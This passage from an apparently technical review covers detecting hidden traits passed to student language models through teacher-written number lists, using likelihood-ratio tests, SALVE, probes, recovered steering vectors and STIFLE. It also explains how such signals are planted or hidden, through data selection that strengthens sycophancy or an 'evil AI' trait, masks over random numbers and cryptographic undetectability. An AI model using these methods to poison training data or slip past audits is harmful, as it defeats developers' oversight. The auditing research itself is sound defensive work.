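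The correlation can also be negative. Suppose a model fills each list with the ten digits from 0 to 9 in a random order. If we record whether each value is 7, ρ is −1/9 and the denominator is zero, because every list contains exactly one 7 and the total number of 7s doesn't vary. A model that tends to avoid repeats also reduces this variation, though not to zero. A test that assumes independence then overestimates the chance variation and can miss real differences.

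The right correction also depends on how the dependence fades with distance. If only neighbouring numbers influence each other directly, a common formula for the effective sample size is *n*(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), which gives about 82,000 for the same ρ of 0.1. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents through psychology experiments, first used this formula, then switched to a bootstrap for one kind of test because the formula had been too strict there. Twenty-six grades rose under the bootstrap and none fell. For number lists, resampling or shuffling whole lists is also safer than trusting a single value of ρ. The formulas are still useful for planning how much data to generate.

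The simplest way to avoid dependence between numbers in the same list is to count only the first one. This leaves 10,000 numbers in the standard dataset, far fewer than the effective sample size of 53,000, so it makes sense mainly when the signal is stronger in the first number than in the others.

### Fewer digits, stronger transfer

Van der Weijden and colleagues found that transfer usually grew as their Qwen teachers' numbers got shorter. They changed only the range of the numbers, using 0 to 999, 10 to 99, or 0 to 9. For each animal, they used an odds ratio to compare how often the trait student and the control student named it.

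A list of ten one-digit numbers has a third as many digits as a list of ten three-digit numbers, so the students learned more from less text. The researchers suggest that a smaller range concentrates the signal, which is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. They also used just one dataset per animal and range, so the spread between their training runs doesn't show how much the result would vary with another dataset.

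Tang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Pythia-160M. As pretraining went on, the preference for dogs transferred more strongly, and the entropy of the first number in the teachers' answers fell, meaning the teachers concentrated on fewer numbers. Many other things change during pretraining, so this doesn't show that the concentration caused the stronger transfer.

A smaller range clearly makes testing easier. The table assumes 100,000 independent, equally common numbers per file, a Bonferroni correction and 80% power.

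| Range | Possible numbers | Average count of each | Smallest detectable rise in one number | Bound for a distance of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 10 | 10,000 | 5% | 1,300 |
| 10 to 99 | 90 | 1,100 | 19% | 3,800 |
| 0 to 999 | 1,000 | 100 | 82% | 13,000 |

Using single digits also makes it practical to test pairs and triples. There are only 100 possible pairs and 1,000 possible triples, so the standard dataset has enough of both to test a distance of 0.05. If the experiment's result holds more widely, short numbers would be the easiest both for a student to learn from and for an auditor to test. But the trait might also shift short numbers less, which would make the shift harder to detect, and the researchers didn't report whether their classifier separated one-digit lists better.

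### What the experiments provide

Experiments have used smaller datasets than a blind search for one altered number would need. The last column again assumes independent numbers, 80% power and a control file of the same size.

| Dataset | Lists | New numbers, at most | Smallest detectable rise in one of 1,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training set | 10,000 | 100,000 | 82% |
| Both halves of Kim and Choi's data, per model | 24,576 | 197,000 | 56% |
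| Teacher's output before filtering | 30,000 | 300,000 | 44% |

A student can still acquire a trait from the smallest of these without identifying which number changed, because training adds up slight evidence from every position in every list. A file can therefore be large enough to transmit a trait but too small for a particular count to detect it.

Chance variation causes a related problem when training students. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, gave teachers a trait with a known steering vector and measured how closely a student's learned vector matched it. A few hundred number lists were enough for an almost exact match when the student was trained on the teacher's full probabilities at every step. When it was trained only on the numbers the teacher had sampled, as in ordinary subliminal learning, the match was much less close even with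 tens of thousands of lists.

The researchers conclude that a few hundred lists provide enough contexts to identify the trait, and that the rest of the data mainly averages out the randomness of sampling. New answers to old requests helped as much as answers to new requests. If the same holds for an auditor, generating more answers to the requests in a file is a good way to improve the control data. The experiment also suggests that reading a model's probabilities could require much less data than counting its outputs.

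Larger datasets transmit more of the teacher's preference. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, training on number lists also shifted students' representations of images towards the teacher's favourite animal or colour. The average shift was 0.81% with 10,000 lists and 5.44% with 100,000.

However, the lists must differ from each other. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) kept the total number of training examples shown to a student at 16,000. When all 16,000 were different, the student named the teacher's animal 34% of the time. With 1,000 examples repeated 16 times, the rate fell to 2%, although the student did just as well at mathematics. Repeated lists don't help a test either, so an auditor should remove exact copies that come from duplication before counting. Otherwise, a file of 1,000 different lists could be mistaken for one of 16,000.

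### When more data stops helping

With enough data, even the difference between two neutral prompts becomes statistically significant. With a million independent numbers per file, an auditor who tests one digit at one position has 80% power to detect a change of about 0.12 percentage points. That is about a quarter of Kim and Choi's 0.50-point threshold for Qwen's numbers.

For a single digit, about 58,000 independent numbers per file are enough to detect a difference of 0.50 points. The standard dataset has nearly that many after the correction for dependence, so it is about the right size for testing one digit but far too small for testing 1,000 separate numbers. Generating more lists from the same two models makes the estimate of their difference more precise, but it doesn't show how much neutral prompts differ from each other. To learn that, the auditor has to generate lists under more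 neutral prompts.

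## Testing with the model's probabilities, activations and weights

Counting 43s ignores the request and the numbers before each 43. An auditor who can run the model that wrote the lists can use this context. The auditor can read the probability the model gave each number where it appeared, examine the model's activations as it processes the lists, or train the model on the lists and see how its weights change.

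### The best test for a known trait

Suppose the auditor knows which model wrote the lists and suspects a particular system prompt, such as the standard instruction to love owls. The auditor runs the model over every list twice, once with the owl prompt and once with a neutral one, and calculates

score = sum over lists of log [ *p*(list | owl prompt) / *p*(list | neutral prompt) ]

The probability of a list is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the request and the tokens before it. The score is the ratio of the list's probability under the owl prompt to its probability under the comparison prompt, so a high score favours the owl prompt. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if both distributions are fully known, no other test has higher power than this one at the same false-alarm rate.

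In an earlier example, the owl instruction raised the probability of 43 from 1.0% to 1.2%. Each 43 at such a point adds log(1.2/1.0), or 0.18, to the score, and any other number subtracts about 0.002. If the owl teacher wrote the lists, the score rises by an average of 0.00019 per choice. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*, measured in nats. A list with five such choices has a *D* of about 0.001.

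When *D* is small, the score for *n* lists averages *nD* if the owl teacher wrote them and −*nD* if the neutral model did. In both cases its standard deviation is about √(2*nD*). The number of lists needed is therefore

*n* = (*z*<sub>threshold</sub> + *z*<sub>power</sub>)² / (2*D*)

For 5% false alarms and 80% power, the two *z* values are 1.645 and 0.84. The first is lower than the 1.96 used earlier because only high scores count as evidence for the trait. With a *D* of 0.001, the auditor needs about 3,100 lists. The 10,000 lists of the standard dataset would be enough for a *D* as small as 0.0003.

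If the trait changed only the overall frequency of 43, counting 43s would work as well as the score. The score works better than counting when the change depends on context, as in the earlier example of even and odd starting numbers, because it uses the probabilities specific to each request.

Prompts seem to change teachers' lists far more than in this example. Hu and colleagues measured a gap of 0.106 between Qwen's loss with the teacher's prompt and with its default prompt. This must be an average per token, because a loss of 0.410 for a whole list would mean that the model gave a typical list a probability of about 66%, which is implausibly high. With 40 tokens per list, the gap is about 4 nats, so a single list favours the true prompt on average by odds of roughly 70 to 1.

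Much of that evidence may have nothing to do with the animal. Hu and colleagues also searched for prompts with a method called GBDA, which produced near-gibberish containing stray words such as "loving" and "Animals". These prompts closed about 60% of the gap but hardly changed Qwen's favourite animal. Kim and Choi found that most of a trait's effect on Qwen's numbers is common to many traits. A high score against a neutral prompt could therefore mean only that the teacher had some unusual instruction. Comparing the owl prompt with the same prompt about cats, dogs and other animals is safer, because the shared effect largely cancels.

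The lemma also requires the probabilities the sampler used. Hu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 but kept Qwen's other default settings, which discard unlikely tokens and penalise repetition. An auditor who scores the lists with the model's unmodified probabilities loses the guarantee of maximum power. The auditor can still get the right false-alarm rate by generating lists from the neutral model with the same settings, scoring them, and using those scores to set the threshold.

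### Searching for an unknown prompt

Without a suspected trait, the auditor can't calculate the numerator of the ratio. One option is to try many candidate prompts. With 1,000 candidates and a Bonferroni correction, the first *z* value rises to 3.89, and the number of lists needed at a *D* of 0.001 rises from 3,100 to about 11,200. That is a modest increase, but the search succeeds only if one of the candidates is close to the real prompt, so prompts about 1,000 different animals won't reveal a preference for a politician.

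Hu and colleagues search for the best-fitting system prompt instead of using the fixed list. They proved that the teacher's own system prompt gives the lowest loss on average over the teacher's answers, and that under mild conditions no other prompt does equally well. The best-fitting prompt should therefore describe the trait. The proof assumes unlimited data, no filter and unmodified sampling, so it is only a guide for real files. It also doesn't show how to find the prompt among all possible texts.

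Their method, SALVE, works in three steps:

1. It puts 128 adjustable vectors, known as a soft prompt, in the place of the system prompt's words. Training on the lists adjusts these vectors to lower the loss, while the model's own weights stay fixed.
2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt. The model often responds with ordinary sentences that describe what the soft prompt has captured.
3. It builds the description one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it samples 16 possible next sentences for each of the four best descriptions so far, tries every result as a system prompt on 256 lists, and keeps the four with the lowest loss.

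SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, using 10,000 lists from each Qwen teacher that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Each run took about 1.5 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The best description for the cat lists began with a "highly enthusiastic and knowledgeable assistant with a profound love for cats". Six other methods, which used the model's gradients to search for words directly, did not identify the animal in any of their 120 runs.

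A fluent description can still be wrong. LARGO, an earlier method that also has the model describe a soft prompt in words, identified the right animal in all 15 runs on the other three datasets but in only 2 of 5 runs on the owl dataset. Its best-fitting prompt for the owl lists described an assistant inspired by the beauty of cats.

The auditor can guard against this by combining the search with the likelihood-ratio test. After running SALVE on half the lists, the auditor scores the other half under the recovered prompt and under copies that name different animals. The comparison is fair because the search did not use the second half. It will show whether "owls" fits better than "cats", but not whether the teacher's real prompt mentioned an animal the auditor didn't try.

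Hu and colleagues also diluted the files by replacing some of the lists with random numbers or with lists from a Qwen model without the trait. As they added more of the teacher's lists, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same point as students began to prefer it.

SALVE did much worse with teachers that had a steering vector instead of a prompt. It named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36, it considered a description that named the animal but chose one that didn't, because that one had a lower loss on the lists. A prompt may not be able to reproduce the way a steering vector changes the model.

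### When no teacher wrote the data

The score for a known trait can also be used to create a hidden signal. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, select examples from an existing dataset instead of having a teacher write new ones. Their data consist of pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better. For each pair, they calculate

weight = change in log *p*(better answer) − change in log *p*(worse answer)

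where the change is the effect of adding a chosen system prompt. They keep the pairs with the highest weights for their length and train a student to prefer the better answers. MIT lecture notes explain the theory behind this: correlations too weak to matter in any one example can add up across a dataset and change the student's behaviour.

Hu and colleagues repeated the selection with a small model, OLMo-2-1B. From 740,000 pairs of answers, they kept the 25,000 that best fitted a prompt for sycophancy, and another 25,000 for a prompt about being an evil AI. Training on these pairs strengthened the chosen trait in OLMo-2-1B and in other models, including Llama and Qwen. For almost every student model, at least one of three SALVE runs produced a description from which a language-model auditor could usually identify the trait. On randomly chosen pairs, SALVE nearly always returned generic prompts,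 so it rarely reported a trait in ordinary data.

These were ordinary answers in words, and nobody has shown that the same selection works for number lists. But in principle, a supplier could have a neutral model write a million lists and keep those that an owl prompt makes more likely. The auditor would then find that the right model wrote every list under a neutral prompt, and would need to ask how the supplier chose them.

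### Classifying the model's activations

An auditor can feed a list to the model and examine the resulting activations instead of the list's probability. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition*, a blog post from August 2025, describes an experiment with this method on Gemma 2 9B. The author fine-tuned five copies of the model to prefer an otter, elephant, raven, wolf or dog, then collected 10,000 lists from each copy and another 10,000 from the original model as control data. The author then fed all the lists to Gemma, trained a probe on 80% of them and tested it on the rest.

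The probe could tell a single list by an animal teacher from a control list with 88.5% accuracy on average, ranging from 86.3% to 91.1% across animals. This is far better than the AUC of 0.53 that a simple classifier reached on the numbers in the panda lists. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the panda teacher got its trait from a system prompt and the Gemma teachers got theirs from fine-tuning.

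A second probe chose among all six sources and was right 34.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Most of its success came from the control lists.

| True source | Share of lists that the six-way probe labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Control | 90.0% |
| Wolf | 31.1% |
| Dog | 27.1% |
| Elephant | 26.7% |
| Raven | 17.9% |
| Otter | 14.2% |

The published figures imply that the probe recognised about 89% of the animal teachers' lists as coming from one. Among those lists, it identified the right animal about 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among five. The probe had learned much about whether a list came from a fine-tuned teacher but very little about which animal that teacher preferred.

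The experiment can't show that the probe detected a liking for animals, because every animal teacher had been fine-tuned and the control model had not. Fine-tuning on a few short answers also changes a model in other ways, which the probe may have detected instead. The dog teacher, for example, lost more than 10 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The raven lists were also among the easiest to recognise, at 90.1%, although the preference for ravens transferred poorly to students. To separate these explanations, the author would need a control model fine-tuned in the same way on answers without a favourite animal. When Kim and Choi used such controls, the differences in digit frequencies between teachers with and without a trait could not be distinguished from noise.

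Even a well-controlled probe needs labelled lists from a teacher with the trait, so it is useful for checking a file against a known source but not for discovering what an unknown teacher prefers.

### Averages and gradients

*From Data to Behavior* (2026), by Mengru Wang and colleagues, presents a method that works without labelled lists. The researchers average the model's activations over an entire training dataset and multiply the average by a chosen strength. They then add the result to the model's activations as it answers test questions, before it is trained on that dataset. If the model starts to name owls, training on the dataset may have the same effect. The method needs only one pass over the data instead of a training run, but someone has to choose the questions. Morgulis and Hewitt point out in *Subliminal Steering* (2026) that this requires knowing the broad topic in advance,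 such as favourite animals or political figures.

Evidence is mixed on whether average activations carry the trait. In the Gemma 2 9B experiment, the author subtracted the average activations for the control lists from the average for the dog teacher's lists and added the difference to the model's activations. This made the model name dogs more often, but it took strengths of 20 to 50 to get about half the effect of training a student on the lists. The difference had almost no similarity to a vector made directly from answers about liking dogs. Hadley and Gultepe did the same kind of subtraction with 512 lists from steered teachers and 512 control lists. The result was unrelated to the teacher's steering vector and had no coherent effect on the model's preferences.

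Gradients worked better. The gradient here shows how a small change to the activations would change the loss on a list. If a teacher wrote its lists with a steering vector added to its activations, adding that vector to the original model should make the lists more probable, which lowers the loss. The average gradient over many lists should therefore point in the opposite direction to the vector.

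Hadley and Gultepe tested this with steering vectors for several animals. They compared each dataset's average gradient with every animal's vector using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Gemma 2B, the gradients clearly correlated with the matching animals' vectors, and adding the average gradient to the activations moderately increased the model's preference for the matching animal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was weaker and steering with the gradient had no coherent effect.

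This audit takes little compute, since the original model only has to run one forward and one backward pass on each of a few hundred lists. But the gradients were too weakly related to the animals to identify them on their own. When Hadley and Gultepe looked for the words that each gradient promoted most, none of the top words were related to the animal. They write that they would probably not have identified the hidden traits without the correct vectors to compare against. For lists from prompted teachers, neither gradients nor activations showed any relevant effect in either model.

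### Training a vector to recover the trait

A single average gradient shows only the first step that training would take. Morgulis and Hewitt ran the training to the end, but they froze the model and added a single vector to its activations across a range of layers. They trained the vector, its strength and the range of layers on 10,000 lists from a steered teacher. They then compared the trained vector with the teacher's original vector, which they had not used in training.

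| Model | Average cosine similarity over nine animals | Range |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.86 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.68 | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.60 |

Unrelated vectors with thousands of components usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so even the lowest of these figures indicates a strong match. The number lists must have contained detailed information about the vector.

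Morgulis and Hewitt then put the recovered vector into words without a list of candidates. They added it to the model at increasing strengths while the model answered 20 short, neutral questions, such as "Where is this?" The answers were normal at low strength and incoherent at high strength. At strengths in between, the model tended to mention the hidden subject. GPT-4o read all the answers and guessed what the vector represented, and another judge scored the guess from 0 to 3. For DeepSeek, the average score was 3.00 for eight of the nine animals and 2.88 for the other.

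The method also recovered whole phrases. When the teacher's vector encoded the claim that Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple, Qwen repeated the claim once the recovered vector was strong enough. Students trained on such lists rarely said the phrase themselves, although training raised its probability. An auditor who only questioned a student could therefore miss a signal that is obvious from the recovered vector. Some phrases were harder to recover. For a statement that everything is hopeless and the world will end, the similarity in Qwen was only 0.16.

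In preliminary experiments, the method failed on lists from prompted teachers. Hadley and Gultepe got the same result with their own version. Vectors trained on steered lists produced stronger preferences than ordinary training did, but vectors trained on prompted lists had no reliable effect. They argue that one vector may be unable to imitate a system prompt, because the prompt changes activations and attention at every layer, though Blank and colleagues disagree, as mentioned earlier.

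The detectors work best when they look for the same kind of thing that gave the teacher its trait. SALVE looks for a prompt and is reliable when the teacher had one. Morgulis and Hewitt look for a vector that acts equally on a continuous range of layers, the same kind they had used to install the trait. An auditor who doesn't know how a teacher acquired its trait would have to try both.

### STIFLE: comparing several datasets from one teacher

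Egan and colleagues make no guess about the trait or how the teacher acquired it. They assume instead that a teacher leaves its trait in everything it writes. A student trained on its number lists and another trained on its code should learn different skills but the same trait. Their method, STIFLE, looks for what the changes in the students' weights have in common:

1. Collect several datasets on different tasks from one teacher.
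2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model on each dataset, and record the change in its weights as one long vector.
3. Average these vectors. Changes specific to one task should mostly cancel, but skills that several tasks share will remain and may be much larger than the trait.
4. Calculate the scatter matrix, which records how much the students' changes vary in each direction and how directions vary together.
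5. Multiply the average by the inverse of this matrix. This shrinks directions in which the students disagree and enlarges those in which they agree.

With *m* students, where Δ<sub>*j*</sub> is the change in student *j*'s weights and Δ̄ is the average change, the calculation is

*S* = (1/*m*) × sum of (Δ<sub>*j*</sub> − Δ̄)(Δ<sub>*j*</sub> − Δ̄)<sup>T</sup>

estimate = *S*<sup>−1</sup> Δ̄, scaled to length 1

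Suppose three students move by 1.05, 0.90 and 1.05 in the direction of a trait, and by 1, 5 and 9 in the direction of a shared skill. The averages are 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill, so the average movement is mostly in the direction of the skill. The variances are 0.005 and 10.67. The two movements are uncorrelated, so multiplying by the inverse of the covariance matrix divides each average by its variance. This gives the trait a weight of 200 and the skill a weight of 0.47.

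Egan and colleagues proved that the estimate points mainly along the trait under three assumptions. First, the trait must appear in every student with the same sign and vary much less, relative to its size, than any shared skill. Second, its strength must not correlate with any of the skills across tasks. Third, the tasks must differ enough for their individual effects to cancel.

They gave Qwen2.5-7B a system prompt about one of nine animals and had it write data for ten tasks, including lists of numbers, names, minerals and musical instruments, as well as code, mathematical reasoning and news summaries. They trained one student per task, estimated the trait direction from nine of the students, and subtracted it from the weight change of the tenth. In every case where they could measure task performance, some amount of subtraction removed the preference for the animal with almost no loss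 of performance.

An auditor can exaggerate a direction to find out what it represents. Egan and colleagues subtracted up to ten times the student's own movement in that direction. At about five to eight times, the model began to mention the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. Beyond that, its output became incoherent. The model mentioned the animal even though subtracting more than the original amount pushes it away from the trait, so the direction may reveal the subject of a trait better than the teacher's attitude to it.

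STIFLE always returns a direction, even when the teacher has no trait. Egan and colleagues present it as a screening procedure and tell users to inspect the result before removing anything. A habit of phrasing or formatting that appears in all the datasets would meet the same mathematical criterion as a trait. An auditor can check for this by running the procedure on datasets from a trait-free teacher and exaggerating the resulting direction in the same way.

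The proof also requires at least two more datasets than shared skills, so nine datasets cover at most seven skills. Each student's weight change had about 20 million components, and nine examples are too few to confirm that all the relevant skills fit this description. The good results on held-out tasks are better evidence than the theorem, but they come from one model, one size of LoRA add-on and one type of trait. The teacher had the same system prompt throughout, and a trait that appears only in some circumstances might not be consistent enough for STIFLE to find.

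The method has nothing to compare when there is only a single file of number lists. Splitting the file into nine parts and training a student on each wouldn't help, because all nine students would learn to continue number lists. This skill would be as consistent across students as the trait, so dividing by the variance could not separate the two.

### What each method requires

All these methods work best with the model that wrote the lists, or the teacher's base model if the teacher was fine-tuned. They differ in what else the auditor needs.

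| Method | Access and data | What the auditor must already know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio test | Token probabilities | A prompt for the trait | Scoring every list twice |
| SALVE (Hu and colleagues) | Weights | Nothing about the trait, but a prompt must be able to describe it | About 1.5 processor hours per run |
| Activation probe | Activations, and labelled lists from a teacher and a matched control | Which lists have the trait | One pass over the lists and a small classifier |
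| Average activations (*From Data to Behavior*) | Activations that the auditor can read and change | Which behaviour to test for | One pass over the lists, then the test questions |
| Average gradients (Hadley and Gultepe) | Gradients | Vectors for the candidate traits | One pass in each direction over a few hundred lists |
| Recovered vector (Morgulis and Hewitt) | Weights | Nothing about the trait, but it must come from a similar steering vector | Training one vector for ten passes over the data |
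| STIFLE (Egan and colleagues) | Weights, and datasets on several tasks from one teacher | Nothing about the trait | Fine-tuning one student per dataset |

SALVE is the best starting point for one file from a known open model, because it needs no candidates and has the strongest results on prompted teachers. Running it several times and checking the answers on held-out lists would take less than a day on one processor. SALVE usually fails on steered teachers, so training a vector as well would cover those cases.

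The largest gap in the evidence is on teachers trained by ordinary fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues tested number lists from prompted and steered teachers, and Morgulis and Hewitt concentrated on steered ones. Yet a developer's model is more likely to pick up an unwanted trait by accident from its training data than from a steering vector. The Gemma 2 9B experiment did use conventionally fine-tuned teachers, but its probe may have detected the fine-tuning instead of the trait. Steering with its average activations made the model name dogs more often only at high strengths.

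## What tests of the numbers alone cannot see

What a student model learns from a list of numbers depends on the model and its training as well as on the list. A file of numbers records neither, so two files with the same test results can have very different effects. In one experiment, even truly random numbers changed a model's favourite animal.

### Random numbers that change a preference

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They took 19,990 requests of the standard kind and used Python's random number generator to fill the answers with numbers from 0 to 999. They controlled only which numbers counted in training, by masking the rest. A masked number stays in the text, where the student reads it before predicting the next one, but it doesn't enter the loss, so the student isn't trained to write it.

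They chose the numbers to mask in four steps:

1. They trained a student on all the random numbers for one pass.
2. They calculated which change to this student's weights would make it more likely to name a target animal, such as the elephant, in answer to 50 questions, compared with 16 other animals.
3. For every number in every answer, they estimated how far training on it would move the student in that direction. They call this the number's influence.
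4. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the same text, but masked the numbers whose influence worked most strongly against the target animal.

The table shows how often Llama-3.2-1B named each animal before training and after training with 27% of the numbers masked, averaged over five training runs.

| Target animal | Untrained model | After training with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 17% | 80% |
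| Cat | 2% | 54% |
| Lion | 13% | 47% |
| Wolf | 4% | 45% |

The method worked better for some of the 17 animals than for others. The rates for snakes, dragons and orangutans reached only 6% to 8%, and the rate for polar bears barely changed. Masking the numbers that favoured an animal instead made the model almost never name it. With a random mask, the rates stayed close to those of the untrained model.

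Masking 10% of the numbers raised the elephant rate to 50%, and masking half raised it to 92%. When Long and Paulo sorted the numbers into ten groups by influence and masked one group at a time, the elephant rate rose steadily from 1% to 50% across the groups, so the effect did not come from only a few numbers.

A uniformity test on the full text would raise false alarms only at its usual rate, because the numbers are uniform and independent. More data, a better classifier or a test of order would not help. The preference comes from the text and the mask together, since training on all of the text left the elephant rate about where it started. If a dataset comes with a mask, or with weights that set how much each token counts in training, the auditor has to check those too.

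Long and Paulo describe the work as preliminary and say they are unsure why it works.

### Whether the retained numbers would pass

An auditor who has the mask can limit the tests to the numbers that count in training. Whether those numbers still look uniform depends on what determines a number's influence.

If influence depended only on the number itself, the mask would remove the same 270 or so numbers wherever they occurred, and a simple count would show that they were missing. If it depended on the context, 64 might count against elephants after some numbers and in their favour after others. The mask could then remove every number equally often, and a frequency test would find nothing. A test that uses context might still detect the pattern, but only if the auditor gave it the right features.

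A chi-square test against a uniform distribution would detect even a weak tendency to mask the same numbers. With ten numbers per answer, about 146,000 remain after masking 27%. Suppose the mask keeps 76% of the occurrences of half the numbers and 70% of those of the other half. At a threshold of 0.05, the test would detect this with a power of over 99%. Long and Paulo write that different numbers work best in different models, which suggests that influence depends at least partly on the number itself. The retained numbers would therefore probably fail the test.

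This test needs no control data, because a mask chosen without regard to the numbers would leave them uniform. But a failure would show only that the mask favours some numbers over others. A mask that skips every number below 100 would fail even if it had nothing to do with animals.

### The same numbers in a different student

The most influential numbers varied between models, even between those trained with the same recipe but different random seeds or data orders. An auditor therefore can't compile a list of elephant numbers that holds for every model.

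A small amount of training also changed which numbers mattered. When Long and Paulo calculated influence with the released Llama model, before any training on the random numbers, masking the numbers calculated to lower the elephant rate raised that rate only to between 25% and 28%. Masking the same shares of numbers using the trained student's rankings raised it to between 50% and 83%.

This dependence on the model fits what *Subliminal Learning*, by Cloud, Le and colleagues, originally found: traits pass only between a teacher and a student with the same base model. Tang and colleagues have since shown that this rule is too strict. They trained thousands of students on number lists, using many training settings, and counted those that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

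| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia-160M, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia-160M, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-160M, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo-1B, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo-1B, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
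| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, far more students beat the controls than chance would explain. For Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, 774 students did so, while chance would produce more than 229 only 5% of the time. But the effects between different models were usually small, and the medians only include students that beat the controls. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. The risk is lower when the teacher and the intended student are different models, but an auditor can't declare a file safe for that reason alone.

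The effect of the number lists depends on the student, even when the students are versions of the same model. Tang and colleagues used each of 13 versions of Pythia-160M, saved at different points in its pretraining, as both teacher and student. Lists from teachers based on one early version gave later versions a stronger preference than they gave that early version. A test on those lists would give the same p-value whichever student trained on them.

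A simple formula described the results well:

transfer ≈ teacher factor × student factor

It explained about 95% to 98% of the variation after a correction for how close together the two versions were in pretraining. Tests of the numbers can at most provide evidence about the teacher factor. Even a strong signal will have little effect if the student factor is close to zero, and a later version of the same student may respond much more strongly.

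### Does transfer depend on LoRA?

The file also doesn't include the training method. Nief and colleagues called subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA because transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the student's weights. If that were generally true, a developer who used full fine-tuning could largely ignore hidden signals in number lists.

Tang and colleagues found the opposite in Pythia-160M, where preferences also passed to students under full fine-tuning. They used plain gradient descent, which needed a much higher learning rate than Adam, the more common training algorithm. A run without transfer may therefore have used the wrong learning rate or too little data.

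Kim and Choi also trained all the weights of their Qwen3-4B students and measured a tiny amount of transfer. They trained one student on lists from a raven-loving teacher and another on lists from a snail-loving teacher. In three sets of lists, the raven student's odds of answering "raven" over "snail" were only about 2% to 4% higher than the snail student's. Nief and colleagues counted how often sampled answers named the animal, and such a count could easily miss a shift this small. LoRA is therefore not necessary for transfer, although the choice of training method can greatly change how strong the transfer is.

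Transfer can seem to disappear, or even reverse, when the system prompt changes after training. Nief and colleagues trained a student on number lists from a teacher that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student named the wolf as its favourite animal in 97.9% of answers under that prompt but in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt, well below the untrained model's 8.9%. Someone who tested it only under the default prompt would conclude that the lists had reduced its preference for wolves.

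The other data in the training set can also matter. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that examples with little effect on their own created a hidden behaviour when mixed with clean examples.

### Large differences that teach little

Kim and Choi tested whether the size of the difference between two files shows how much a student would learn from them. They changed the lists from their raven and snail teachers, then measured how much difference and how much transfer remained.

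The most visible difference was that teachers that love large or fast animals tended to write larger numbers. This can be measured by subtracting the share of numbers below 300 from the share of numbers that are 700 or more. The result was noticeably higher for a lion-loving teacher than for a neutral model, and across 28 animals it had a correlation of 0.50 with the logarithm of the animal's body weight. A frequency test could detect this pattern, which also has an obvious connection with the trait.

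The students did not seem to learn from the difference in the balance of large and small numbers between the raven and snail lists. Kim and Choi practically eliminated this difference by resampling whole answers until both lists had the same average first digit. Transfer was then 104% of its original level, compared with 83% after they resampled the lists according to an unrelated quantity. The gap between these two figures could easily be due to chance.

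Next, they prevented both teachers from writing certain characters at certain positions. Banning four of these character-position combinations left 64% of the transfer to students. Banning 14 left only 26%, although the difference between the two teachers' character frequencies was still 81% as large as before.

The log-likelihood ratio between the two teachers, which measures how strongly each token indicates which teacher wrote it, was a better guide to transfer. Kim and Choi calculated it by scoring the lists with both teachers' probabilities, as in the best test for a known trait. The ratio fell to 53% under the wider ban and stayed at 98% after they equalised the first digits, so it moved in the same direction as transfer. But calculating it requires both teachers, and its correlation with transfer across all the datasets was only 0.41. That correlation came from differences between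 the types of manipulation. Among datasets with the same manipulation, a higher ratio did not predict more transfer.

Frequencies are a poor guide, possibly because early choices affect later ones. Suppose two teachers differ only in how often they begin a list with a large number, and both then tend to write numbers of similar size. Their frequencies will differ at every position, but a student can learn which teacher wrote the list only from the first number, because both teachers assign the same probabilities to each later number given the numbers before it.

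In another test, Kim and Choi fixed all the new numbers in advance, so the teachers controlled only the punctuation, the spacing and when to stop. The two teachers' answers were identical in 92% to 93% of cases, but all five raven students still favoured "raven" slightly less than the corresponding snail students did. Small differences between the teachers' answers can therefore affect a student, though not necessarily in the direction of the teacher's trait.

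These results come from one model and mostly from one pair of animals, and the percentages describe changes in a very small effect. They show that a larger frequency difference does not always mean more transfer, but they are too limited to give a general rule for predicting transfer from the frequency difference.

Even datasets from the same source can differ in how well they transmit a trait. Nief and colleagues found that transfer depended much more on the random seed they used to generate a dataset than on the seed they used to train the student. Datasets generated with different seeds come from the same teacher, prompt and settings, and therefore from the same distribution. A two-sample test should find no difference between them, even if one transmits the trait much better.

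### What cryptography makes undetectable

Someone who wants to hide a signal can also exploit the limits of computing. A cryptographic pseudorandom generator uses a short secret key as its seed, so anyone with the key can reproduce its output exactly. But a secure generator satisfies the following condition for every test that runs in a feasible amount of time without the key:

| *P*(test flags the generator's output) − *P*(test flags truly random bits) | ≈ 0

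More precisely, as the key gets longer, this difference shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key's length. The condition covers NIST's suite, classifiers, kernel tests and any feasible test invented later. Testing a larger file doesn't help, because the condition holds for every length of output the generator could feasibly produce.

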